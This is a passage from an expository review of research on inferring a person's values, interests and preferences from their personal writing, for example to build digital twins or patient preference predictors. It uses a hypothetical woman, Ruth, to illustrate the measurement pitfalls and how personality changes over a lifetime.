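kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if the answers were shuffled)

Shuffling here means pairing the model's answers with participants' answers at random. Kappa will be around 0 if the model's answers for Ruth fit her no better than its answers for other people, and 1 if they all match hers exactly.

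| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | .41 |
| Power over resources | 49.2% | .11 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | .08 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | .01 |
| **Average of all nineteen** | **63.6%** | **.25** |

For the last of the five values, thinking for oneself, the model's estimates were within a point three times out of four, but they did not distinguish people who valued it more from those who valued it less. Nearly everyone in the group probably rated it highly. The questionnaire also contributed to the problem, because participants' answers to its three items on this value were barely correlated. For humility, the model was often off by two points or more, yet it was better at distinguishing humble people from the rest than it was at making such distinctions for any other value.

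Yun and colleagues report an overall correlation of about .58 "at the value level" between the model and the survey. That wording indicates that the correlation is across the nineteen values, not across people, so much of it could come from knowing what people in general care about. The figure happens to equal GPT-5.1's no-text baseline on the World Values Survey.

Even word counts can produce correlations that high. Fischer and colleagues compared the average counts for the ten values with the group's average ratings and found correlations of .62, .57 and .52 in their three studies. The .52 came from the stories about pictures, in which the correlation across people was .01. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared the dictionary's ranking of each person's ten values with that person's own ranking, before and after removing what everybody shares. The correlation fell from .33 to .10 on Facebook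 and from .41 to .20 in the essays. For ratings by someone close to the person, they cite a fall from .80 to .66.

So the .58 doesn't show that the model could tell these twenty people apart. The kappas are better evidence that it could, to some degree. A kappa above zero is never higher than the ordinary correlation for the same pairs of answers, because rating everyone too high or too low reduces kappa but not the correlation. An average kappa of .25 therefore suggests that the model did better than the dictionary's .07 to .16. That conclusion is tentative, because each kappa rests on about sixty answers and part of it may reflect differences between the items. Hardly anybody, for example, admits to wanting expensive things to show off. The percentages also fit 21 sets of answers better than 20, so the table may include someone who isn't among the participants described.

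### What the model misread

Some of the largest errors involved values that never came up in a participant's chats. One participant rated the security of his country at 5 out of 6. The model, answering on his behalf, gave it a 2 with the explanation "not really something I think about", treating the absence of the subject as indifference. Another participant hadn't discussed the subject either, but the model matched his rating of 5 by drawing on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. It could infer an undiscussed value only when other topics in the chats provided evidence of it.

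The model also read too much into small details. It concluded that one man didn't care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had rated wealth a 5 and called the connection "super forced". The three items on wealth were a particular problem because the model's answers to them didn't correlate. It seemed to treat being rich, having influence through money and owning things that show off wealth as separate values, while participants treated them as much the same. The model's distinctions may be reasonable, and Ruth might well agree with them, but they made it worse at predicting how people answer. That is worrying for Ruth's archive, because so much of it is about money.

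A related mistake was to confuse a feeling with a value. One woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model rated the importance she placed on never being shamed by anyone at 6, with a stated confidence of 95%. She rated it at 3 and said she didn't much care what others thought of her. Often feeling ashamed is closer to neuroticism than to a goal. Ruth's sleepless nights over her accounts could mislead a program in the same way, because they show that money worries her but not how much she would sacrifice for security.

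Across the group, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that it picked up this bias from its training data. If so, more text from one person may not correct this, and researchers would need to calibrate the model against many people's own answers.

The explanations misled participants even when their own ratings were right. When the man who had given national security a 5 read that he didn't think about it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." He accepted this over his own rating only because the topic hadn't come up in a month of small talk. Another participant gave caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. After reading the reasoning, she granted that she cared about nature but did little for it, though the item asks only about caring. Others realized they had misread a question, so it made sense for them to change their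 minds.

Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, but their conviction is limited evidence that it can. They had just spent two hours with a model's fluent account of their own values, and an observer cannot tell whether such an account gave them a useful correction or persuaded them of a mistake. A future study could give some people an equally fluent argument for a wrong score and count how many accept it.

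A lifetime's archive would leave fewer gaps than a month of chat, and one kebab would affect the estimates less among thirty years of meals. But Day kept asking questions and raising new topics. Nobody does that in a notebook, so even a long archive could omit subjects Ruth takes for granted. The participants were also about thirty years younger than Ruth. The study dates from the summer of 2025, so a current model may make fewer of these mistakes, but it may also explain the remaining ones more persuasively. Ruth should therefore rate her own values before reading any model's conclusions about them.

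## Predicting interests, opinions and choices

An agent working for Ruth needs to know whether she would like a ticket to a lecture, whether she would sign a neighbour's petition, and which of two flights she would take. It rarely needs to know how highly she rates security, and value scores like that don't narrow down the answers much, since two people who both put security first may still disagree about the petition. Researchers have therefore also tried having a model predict the answers directly.

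### From topics to interests

Interests look like the easiest place to start, because software is good at working out what a text is about. An older method, the topic model, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The expected frequency of a word in a document is then

*p*(word) = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the document × word's probability within the topic)

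Suppose an entry in Ruth's notebook is 70% about accounts and 30% about gardening. If "balance" makes up 2% of the words in the accounts topic and 0.1% in the gardening topic, it should make up about 1.4% of the entry. The software starts without knowing the topics or their shares. It adjusts both until the expected word frequencies are close to the real ones across the whole archive. Someone then has to name each resulting list of words, such as "boiler, plumber, radiator, quote".

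A newer method represents the meaning of each passage as a set of numbers and groups passages whose numbers are close together. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to summarise the papers of 117 computer scientists, then grouped the papers in this way.

Both methods measure how much someone writes about a subject, and people write about a subject for many reasons. Here are some invented figures for Ruth.

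| Topic | Share of her words | Why she writes about it | When she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug leaflets | 30% | Duty: she has queries for the client | The contract ends |
| Money | 8% | Worry | A large invoice gets paid |
| Train times | 3% | Habit: she texts her sister from every platform | Her sister moves abroad |
| The South Sea Bubble | 0.5% | Interest | She hasn't yet |

Ranking the topics by frequency puts Ruth's one real interest last. The final column is a better guide, because an interest should outlast any practical reason for writing about it. A program could look for subjects that she brings up unprompted and returns to when nobody needs her to. It would still miss interests that leave little text. For example, if she plays the piano every evening, that might show up only in an email from the tuner.

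Researchers can check a list of inferred interests against an interest inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate how much they would enjoy various activities. They can also build the list from what Ruth wrote up to the end of one year and compare it with what she reads and attends in the next, before her interests have had much time to change. In both cases, the list has to be more accurate than a guess based on what women of Ruth's age usually enjoy. The studies below test predicted answers rather than interests, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate such a list would be.

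### Building and scoring a digital twin

To build a digital twin, researchers usually put information about a person into a language model's prompt. They then ask the model questions that the real person has also answered, keeping those answers out of the prompt. The simplest score is the share of answers that match exactly. For answers on a scale, many researchers use a measure of closeness:

closeness = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale)

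If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the closeness is 1 − 1/6, or .83. This measure is forgiving, because always choosing the middle would score .75 on average if people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale. Researchers therefore also report the correlation across people and compare the spread of the twins' answers with the spread of the people's answers.

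Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used all of these except exact matching. They recruited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each took part in some of 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and answered the new questions on that person's behalf.

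| What the model received | Closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | .748 | .197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| No model, random answers | .629 | .001 |

The difference in closeness between the first two rows is too small to be statistically reliable. On a seven-point scale, the full twins missed by about a point and a half. All those earlier answers brought them less than a tenth of a point closer than the no-text baseline. (The baseline's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

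The earlier answers helped more with ranking people. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve without the twins' answers getting any closer to people's own. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the full twins are in the right order. But with a correlation of .197, twins put two people in the right order only about 56% of the time.

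The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of the model given no information than to those of the people they represented, and closest to those of the demographic twins. Peng and colleagues count the narrow spread as a distortion, which it is when simulating a population. But it is partly desirable when an agent is guessing on behalf of one person, because by Cronbach's result, guesses that correlate with the truth at only .2 should vary about a fifth as much as people do.

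Other errors would be more serious in an agent. The twins did better on factual questions than the people they modeled and accepted hiring by algorithm more readily. They were also more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. They strongly tended to stick with default options in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, which suggests that the model was drawing on the published result.

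Better models don't seem to be enough to fix this. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was .232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same background data, using other participants' answers to each outcome, but its correlation stayed below .29 even with data from 650 people. Much of the problem is probably in the data. Hundreds of answers to personality tests and reasoning puzzles are little help in predicting whether someone will share an article, and a long archive could be no more help in predicting a particular choice.

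### Interviews and survey panels

Two other studies got much more out of personal data. The first, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. (This is a different Park from the one who led the Facebook study.) The interviews averaged 6,491 words and covered participants' life stories and views on current issues. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of opinions and circumstances.

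Always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3% of people's answers, and twins built from demographics matched only 60.4%. Twins built from the interviews reached 69.4%, and adding survey answers raised this to 72.8%. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The combined twins' answers also matched the person's answers more often than they matched a generic model's, whereas Peng and colleagues found the opposite.

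The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only to 68.7%, so the twins were using what people said more than how they said it. With a random fifth of the transcript, roughly 1,300 words, the twins still reached 67.1%. An archive like Ruth's contains plenty of facts that support this kind of inference, though nobody has asked her to go through her life topic by topic.

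The interviews did not help predict choices involving real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. The twins' average error was .27 of the scale with demographics alone and .29 with interviews and surveys, while guessing the group's average for everyone gave .28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture what people say they value but not how they act on it when something is at stake. An agent that spends Ruth's money should therefore be cautious about relying on her opinions about money.

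The second study, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Each twin received up to 766 of a person's answers and predicted 183 others. The study used three open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. With one of them, Qwen 3, accuracy was about .65 without personal data, .71 with demographics and .76 with all the personal data. Across all the set-ups, the best accuracy was .788 and the best correlation across people was .590, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found.

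The gains were largest on questions where the usual answer is a poor guess. Accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions and by only 2.2 on the easiest third. This is encouraging because an agent most needs personal data when its user is unusual.

### Why the headline figures can't be compared

The best-known figure for digital twins is 85%, from the original version of Park and colleagues' study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the twins did not give the right answer 85% of the time. The figure is a ratio:

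normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency makes sense, since a twin can't be expected to predict answers that people change within two weeks. With the latest results, the interview twins score 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%. But choosing the most common answer every time, without any information about the person, would score 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, so the division also makes a generic guess look more accurate than it is.

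The studies also define accuracy differently. Park and colleagues required an exact match on the survey questions, Peng and colleagues gave credit for close answers, and Kinzinger and Hartmann used either standard depending on the question.

The correlations have the problem described earlier with the World Values Survey. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team calculated its correlations across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Park's demographic twins correlated at .73 with participants' Big Five scores, but guessing the sample average for everyone would have produced the same average error.

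| Study | Information about each person | Questions predicted | Gain over demographics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Answers to 500 questions | New studies on other subjects | 0.2 points |
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey answers | Social survey | 12.4 points |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Answers to 766 questions | Other questions from the same survey | 5.6 points (Qwen 3) |

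Gains are easier to compare than levels, though gains also depend on the scoring rules. The third column probably explains much of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided one survey's questions at random, so a twin could be given several answers closely related to the one it had to predict. Their sample also included refugees and other migrants, and about a fifth of the test questions concerned migration and integration. People differ a great deal on such questions, and their other answers make these differences easy to predict. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict reactions to things the person had never been asked about.

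An agent with access to Ruth's archive will face both kinds of question. If she has written emails about six earlier flights, predicting the seventh is like filling in a missing survey answer. Using those same emails to predict how she would choose a care home for her mother is more like Peng and colleagues' test.

These three studies built their twins from surveys and interviews, in which everyone answered the same carefully chosen questions, rather than from archives. Di Cursi and colleagues built theirs from writing, but only short samples of Facebook posts. An archive has far more detail than an interview but far less coverage, so it is unclear which would work better.

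Findings also conflict on whether to give the model a summary or the original material. Park and colleagues lost less than a point of accuracy by using summaries, and Peng and colleagues lost almost nothing by shortening the data to a tenth of its length. Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results from the original questions and answers. One participant had chosen "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed, but the summary recorded only that she did not get annoyed. An agent that works from a summary of Ruth's archive should be able to look up the passages the summary is based on.

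### Models built from an author's own works

The philosopher Daniel Dennett left a better record of his opinions than most people do. In a 2023 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on his writings. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, collected four answers to each from the model, and asked readers to pick out Dennett's. Experts on his work chose correctly about half the time, compared with a fifth expected from guessing. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did close to what guessing would produce.

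This shows that a model can write answers that sound like Dennett to people who know his work. It doesn't show that the model takes the positions he would take, because an answer can sound like him and still reach a conclusion he would reject. Dennett had also spent decades publishing work on philosophical questions, whereas Ruth has no comparable body of writing about layovers.

Gu and colleagues set a harder task. They gave models the earlier papers of prominent AI researchers and asked how each researcher would approach a problem from their most recent topic. A smaller model then rated, from 1 to 5, how closely the result matched the reasoning in the researcher's actual paper. These are the results for GPT-5.1:

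| What the model received | Similarity to the real paper |
|---|---|
| Another researcher's papers | 3.49 |
| The researcher's own earlier papers | 3.62 |
| No papers | 3.64 |
| The actual reasoning from the later paper | 3.99 |

A researcher's own papers worked no better than no papers, though they did work better than someone else's, which is the comparison Gu and colleagues emphasise. The results followed the same order with three other models. Someone else's papers may have distracted the models.

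Three doctoral students also judged a hundred outputs from each of two models. They thought the researcher's way of thinking had carried over to the new topic in 2% of cases for GPT-5.1 and none for Qwen 3. More than half the time, the models had merely imitated the earlier work, for instance by reusing its methods. The students agreed only moderately, and choosing a research approach is very different from choosing a flight. Still, a model with Ruth's archive could make the same mistake by recommending the hotel she liked in 2015 without working out why she liked it.

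### Predicting a patient's choice of treatment

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

In many countries, relatives in this position have to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into two parts, predicting what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that following that decision is right. A model can help only with the first part. Relatives often get the prediction wrong despite trying hard, and many find the responsibility distressing.

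An earlier proposal, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces to 2007, was to survey many people about their wishes and predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning a language model on material about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts, health records and any completed questionnaires. The model would train more heavily on the medically relevant material and predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how sure she would be.

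Some critics say that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband remembers his wife saying she would never want a feeding tube, doctors will take that seriously even if he doesn't know why she said it. Another objection is that people may not want anyone to infer their wishes from their social media posts. The reply is that use should be voluntary wherever possible and that people should be able to exclude sources. That works for people who are asked in time, but Earp and colleagues take no position on what to do about people who were never asked.

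They concede that such a model could sound more certain than it should, and say it would need a way to calculate and state its confidence. That will be difficult if newer models share the fault Piastra and Catellani found in GPT-4o, whose confidence stayed high as the evidence disappeared.

The claim that the model would rely on the patient's own values also needs testing. Peng and colleagues' twins had hundreds of personal answers but still responded much like twins built from demographics. A model fine-tuned on a patient's emails could likewise give the answer it predicts for a woman of 26. The original objection would then apply again, but it would be harder to notice. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this is avoidable, since their combined twins' answers matched the person's more often than they matched a demographic prediction. Developers could check for the problem by comparing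 the model's answers with those of the no-text baseline.

Checking whether a prediction is correct is harder, because the patient can't confirm it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest asking people who can still decide for themselves about hypothetical illnesses, then comparing their answers with predictions from a model and their relatives. This is probably the best available test, though people may choose differently when they are ill.

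The 2026 paper reports that other researchers, including Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the proposal, have since built a prototype with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. They reported that it did at least as well as relatives typically do. Whether 70.6% is impressive depends on how often predicting the most common choice for everyone would be right. The prototype used different machine-learning methods from the ones Earp and colleagues proposed, so it does not test a language model fine-tuned on someone's writing. Earp and colleagues had not finished their own prototype as of April 2026.

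Earp and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' 85% as a sign that language models can predict preferences almost as reliably as people repeat their own answers. But the calculation above shows that a generic guess would achieve most of that score. Another reason for doubt is that personal data did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games.

Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested the most promising version of the idea, which is to use the model while the patient can still answer. The model would draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments the patient would accept, and the patient would correct it. If Ruth had written in 2009 that she would rather die than live as her father did in his last year, the draft could quote that sentence and she could say whether she still meant it.

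## Allowing for change over a lifetime

Ruth was thirty-five when she wrote that she would rather die than live as her father did in his last year. She is now fifty-two, and much of her archive is older than that sentence. How well these writings describe her today depends on how much people change over such periods. That is hard to judge from the archive alone, because a lot besides Ruth has changed in thirty years.

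### Four kinds of change

Trust in other people is a useful example because researchers have measured it from text at several points in time. In *Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language*, Giorgi, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on the Facebook posts of more than 19,000 people who had also rated statements about how much they trusted others. Trusting people wrote more about friends, plans and trips, while distrustful people swore more and generalized more about "people". Suppose we use this model to score Ruth's writing year by year, and her score changes.

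The writer may have changed relative to other people. If a client cheated her in 2011 and she has been warier than most of her friends ever since, she now ranks lower among them in trust than she did before. Psychologists track this kind of change with rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on one characteristic at two times.

Ruth may also have changed as most people do. Giorgi and colleagues cite research from many countries that found older people more trusting than younger ones. If Ruth's trust has risen at the usual pace, she is more trusting than she was at twenty-five but ranks the same among people her age. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents' vocational interests* makes the same distinction for interests, and points out that a group's average can shift while the ranking within it stays the same, or the reverse.

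Or her circumstances may have changed. Facebook users who wrote words such as "flight", "packing" and "airport" tended to be more trusting. In 2020 Ruth stopped travelling, like nearly everyone else, so her trust score would have dropped even if she trusted people as much as before.

Finally, the language may have changed while Ruth was writing. Giorgi and colleagues found that positive emotion was more closely linked to trust than any other word category they tested, and the most common item in that category was the smiley ":)". Ruth's emails from 1996 contain no smileys, her messages from 2010 are full of them, and by 2020 she had switched to emoji. A program that counts smileys but not emoji would score her as more trusting in 2010 than in 1996 or 2020.

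The ideal way to separate these is to compare each year of Ruth's writing with writing from the same year and genre by other people her age. Good figures are available for subtracting ordinary change with age. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. (This is a different Wright from the one who led the study of streams of thought.) Between ages 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by .78 standard deviations, openness by .54 and neuroticism by .40, while conscientiousness rose by .48 and agreeableness by .22.

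For extraversion, that is about .01 a year. So if Ruth's score fell by .8 between twenty-two and fifty-two, roughly .3 of that drop is what happens to most people. If moving from letters to text messages lowered everybody's score by another .2, only the remaining .3 is a change in Ruth's rank. The .2 is invented, and nobody has the comparison group needed to estimate the real figure for private notebooks. A rough substitute is to follow one channel for as long as it lasts, such as her messages to her sister, so that at least the reader stays the same.

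It is worth asking Ruth whether she has changed, but she may underestimate how much. Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents rated the Big Five traits as changing less than almost anything else on the list. But in the surveys, those traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction.

### How well people keep their rank

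Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 152 studies and adjusted the results to a gap of 6.7 years between tests. Rank-order stability was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at thirty and about .74 between fifty and seventy. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of almost 180,000 people, found the same rise in early life but little increase after twenty-five. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found that stability declined again after fifty in an Australian panel, though not in every sample. The findings conflict for people of Ruth's age, but there is little dispute that people's rank relative to others is less settled before the mid-twenties, so her college notebooks are weaker evidence about her present self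 than their age alone would suggest.

Studies over longer gaps have produced a wide range of results. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* covered six years of early adulthood. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to twelve years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered the longest gap and also reviews the other three studies in this table.

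| People | Gap | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 6 years | .56 on average |
| Mexican-origin adults, 26 to 65 at the start | up to 12 years | .66 to .80 |
| Middle-aged men, about 77 at the end | 30 years | .28 to .74 |
| Hawaiian schoolchildren, rated by teachers and later by themselves | about 40 years | .00 to .29 |
| Harvard students, 22 at the start | about 45 years | .19 to .38 |
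| Scottish schoolchildren, 14 at the start | 63 years | .12 at most |

The study in the last row appears to show no continuity between personality at fourteen and in old age. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. Six decades later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six, and someone who knew each of them well rated them too. None of the six showed a significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings.

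But the raters had changed as well as the people. Even at seventy-seven, self-ratings and ratings by friends or relatives, made at about the same time, correlated at only .26 to .48. A teacher's ratings and a spouse's later ratings would therefore not agree very well even if the person had stayed the same. The pupils who came back had also been more dependable than average at school, and a narrower range of scores lowers correlations. Using a model that allowed for differences between raters, Harris and colleagues estimated a stability of .26 for moods and .22 for conscientiousness. Only the first was statistically significant, and its plausible range was almost zero to .50. An archive has an advantage here because the same person wrote all of it and the same program can score it.

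The best evidence on Schwartz's values comes from *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of the ten values. Rank-order stability over the twelve years averaged .44, with self-direction the most stable at .48 and power the least at .38. An earlier Australian study, which covered only two years, also found self-direction the most stable and power the least. In the Dutch study, stability was lowest in the youngest generation, at .34, and highest among baby boomers, at .47. For Ruth's generation it was .43.

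Leijen and colleagues also correlated each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The correlations averaged .61, though they are partly that high because most people rank the values in a similar order.

People's average values also shift with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years, and found that values kept changing until about age forty. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. If Ruth's letters from her twenties are full of ambition and her recent ones are about her family, she may have changed only as much as the average person, and still be as ambitious compared with people her age as she was then.

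Vocational interests settle at about the same age as traits. Their rank-order stability barely changes during adolescence, rises sharply between about eighteen and twenty-two, and then holds steady until forty. Schultz, Connolly and colleagues point out in *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood* that few studies go further into adulthood. The interests studied are also broad, such as artistic or hands-on work, so their stability is weak evidence that someone who loved reading about the South Sea Bubble at thirty still does.

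### Separating change from noise

A stability of .44 sounds as though people's values were thoroughly reshuffled in twelve years. They probably weren't, because the same questionnaire gave an average correlation of only .54 when people took it again after a single year. If real change had caused that drop, and had carried on at the same rate, the correlation after twelve years would have been .54 to the twelfth power, or less than .001. A better description has two parts:

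observed correlation = reliability × (yearly stability)^years

The one-year and twelve-year figures from Leijen and colleagues fit this equation if the reliability is .55 and the yearly stability is .98. The equation then predicts a correlation of .52 over three years, and they found .525. On this estimate, the underlying values correlate at about .80 over twelve years, and most of the apparent change is noise, including moods that come and go within a year.

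Traits seem to change at a similar rate. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a researcher's review of the older studies, gives corrected stabilities of .81 over ten years and .36 over fifty, almost exactly what a yearly stability of .98 would produce. For Allport's Study of Values, the corrected ten-year stabilities range from .68 to .90.

Scores from text drift much faster than scores from questionnaires. Giorgi and colleagues divided the posts of 2,370 users into four half-years, from the second half of 2009 to the first half of 2011, and scored trust separately in each. Scores from neighbouring half-years correlated at .68 to .74. With one half-year in between, the correlation was .64, and between the first and the last it was .57. The first and last half-years are one year further apart than neighbouring ones, and their correlation was about a fifth lower. Correlations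 for the Dutch values questionnaires took eleven years to fall by as much.

Some of the difference may be real, because the full sample's average age was 23 and trust may be less settled at that age. But what young people write about also changes quickly. Among the youngest users, trusting people mentioned tests and exams, while among those over 23 they mentioned the office and flights. Someone who left school in 2010 would have moved from the first set of words to the second, and the model might have scored that as a change in trust. The samples were also short, about 4,200 words per person over the whole period in the wider study, and the model counted words and phrases. A current language model might be less affected by a change of subject, but nobody has published the same test with one. Until somebody does, a jump in one of Ruth's scores from one year to the next is better evidence that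 her circumstances changed than that her values did.

### What an old letter is worth

Suppose a program scores the letters that people wrote at twenty-two, and its scores correlate at .4 with the values they held then. That would be better than any of the word-counting methods managed. Suppose also that those values correlate at .5 with the values the same people hold today. The expected correlation between the old letters and today's values is the product:

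.4 × .5 = .2

At a correlation of .4, the program ranks two people correctly 63% of the time, and at .2, 56% of the time. An estimate of Ruth's values today should also be half as far from the average as an estimate of her values at twenty-two.

The multiplication works only if the letters contain no clue to Ruth's values today beyond what they reveal about her values when she wrote them. A letter in which she planned, at twenty-two, to take orders only until the loan was paid off would break this rule, because it would predict her later values better than her values at the time would. The stability figure must also come from people of about her age over a similar gap, and people whose values the program infers well must change as much as everyone else.

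The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the .5 measures the stability of people's values and not of their questionnaire answers. The medical students' trait scores correlated at .68 between the first and third years and at .69 between the third and sixth. Multiplying these gives .47 between the first and sixth years, but the actual correlation was .56. The product is too low because noise reduces both of the shorter correlations, so multiplying them counts the noise in the third-year questionnaire twice. If Ruth's .5 came from questionnaires with a reliability of .7, the underlying stability would be .5 / .7, or .71, and the old letters should correlate with a questionnaire she fills in today at about .29. The estimate of .2 is therefore right if the .5 was already corrected for noise, and too low if it wasn't.

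### Windows, discounts, periods and turning points

The simplest way to allow for change is to read only the last year or two of a person's writing. This suits preferences such as which airport Ruth uses, because the latest evidence replaces everything before it. It works badly for values, because a year's events dominate that year's writing. If Ruth's mother moved into a care home in the spring, her recent writing would make Ruth seem to think about little except safety and family.

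Gradual discounting keeps the old text but gives it less weight:

weight = (1/2)^(age of the text / half-life)

The result depends heavily on the half-life. At a yearly stability of .98, a correlation takes 34 years to halve. At the rate Giorgi and colleagues' text scores drifted, it takes a little over three years. These figures are only rough guides to the half-life, since the best weights also depend on how much text survives from each period, but they suggest that a program should discount evidence about values and traits slowly and evidence about current concerns quickly. Narrow characteristics probably need a shorter half-life than broad ones, since *Personality Stability and Change* found that the facets within each trait were less stable than the trait itself. One could also test several half-lives by using each to build a profile from what Ruth wrote up to 2020, then keep the one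 whose profile best predicts the choices she made in 2021.

No single half-life works for a lasting commitment. Suppose Ruth stopped eating meat in 1998. She wrote forty notebook entries about it that year and has hardly mentioned it since, because everyone who cooks for her knows. With a half-life of five years, each entry now has about 2% of its original weight, and all forty together weigh less than one email written today. Last month she sent two emails ordering a leg of lamb for her mother's birthday lunch. An agent that relied on the weighted total would infer that Ruth eats meat and book her a table at a steakhouse.

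A decision stays in force until Ruth reverses it, so an agent shouldn't discount it with age as it would an old measurement of her mood. The agent should keep a separate list of commitments, each with its date and source passage, and give each one full weight until something in the archive contradicts it. People don't always announce that they have started eating meat again, so if Ruth hasn't mentioned a commitment for years, the agent should ask her about it before making an expensive booking that depends on it.

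A third approach is to write separate profiles for separate periods. If the yearly stability is .98, someone's values at the start and end of a decade correlate at about .82, so treating ten years as one period loses little. We can also be more confident in a value that ranks high in three separate decades than in one that ranks high in a single long average, because a few intense years could produce the high average. But the boundaries between periods are arbitrary. If Ruth changed in the middle of a decade, the profile for that decade will blend her earlier and later values and match neither.

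Looking for turning points avoids that. The program tries splitting the archive at every possible date and picks the split that gives the smallest sum of squared differences between each year's score and the average for its side. Suppose Ruth's self-direction scores from 2000 to 2005 are .2, .3, .1, .9, 1.0 and .8. With one average for all six years, the squared differences add up to .775. Splitting after 2002, when she went freelance, reduces the total to .04.

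That split could still be due to chance, because any uneven series has a best place to divide it. Shuffling the years and repeating the search shows how often chance produces a split as clean. With only six scores, one shuffle in ten does so by putting the three low ones together at one end. A longer series would be more convincing, as would choosing the date before looking at the scores. Smallenbroek and colleagues list parenthood, stressful experiences and migration among the events that may alter what people value, and Ruth can give the dates of any that happened to her.

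Even a real break in a person's scores may reflect a change in what they were writing, or to whom, rather than in their values. If Ruth's self-direction score jumps in 2003 only in her email, the most likely reason is that she stopped writing to a boss. If it also jumps in her notebooks and her messages to her sister, she probably did change.

For most archives, the best starting point is to profile traits and values separately for each period, keep the list of commitments alongside those profiles, and use only recent writing for everyday preferences. Turning points are most useful for deciding where one period ends and the next begins.

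### Testing assistants on changed preferences

A language model that reads the whole history at once uses none of these methods explicitly, so it may not give recent changes the right weight. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has always liked spicy food and has just had a wisdom tooth out. Asked to order dinner, current agents typically order something spicy, even though they can recall the extraction when asked about it. According to Song and colleagues, earlier tests missed this failure because they consisted mostly of questions about the user rather than tasks.

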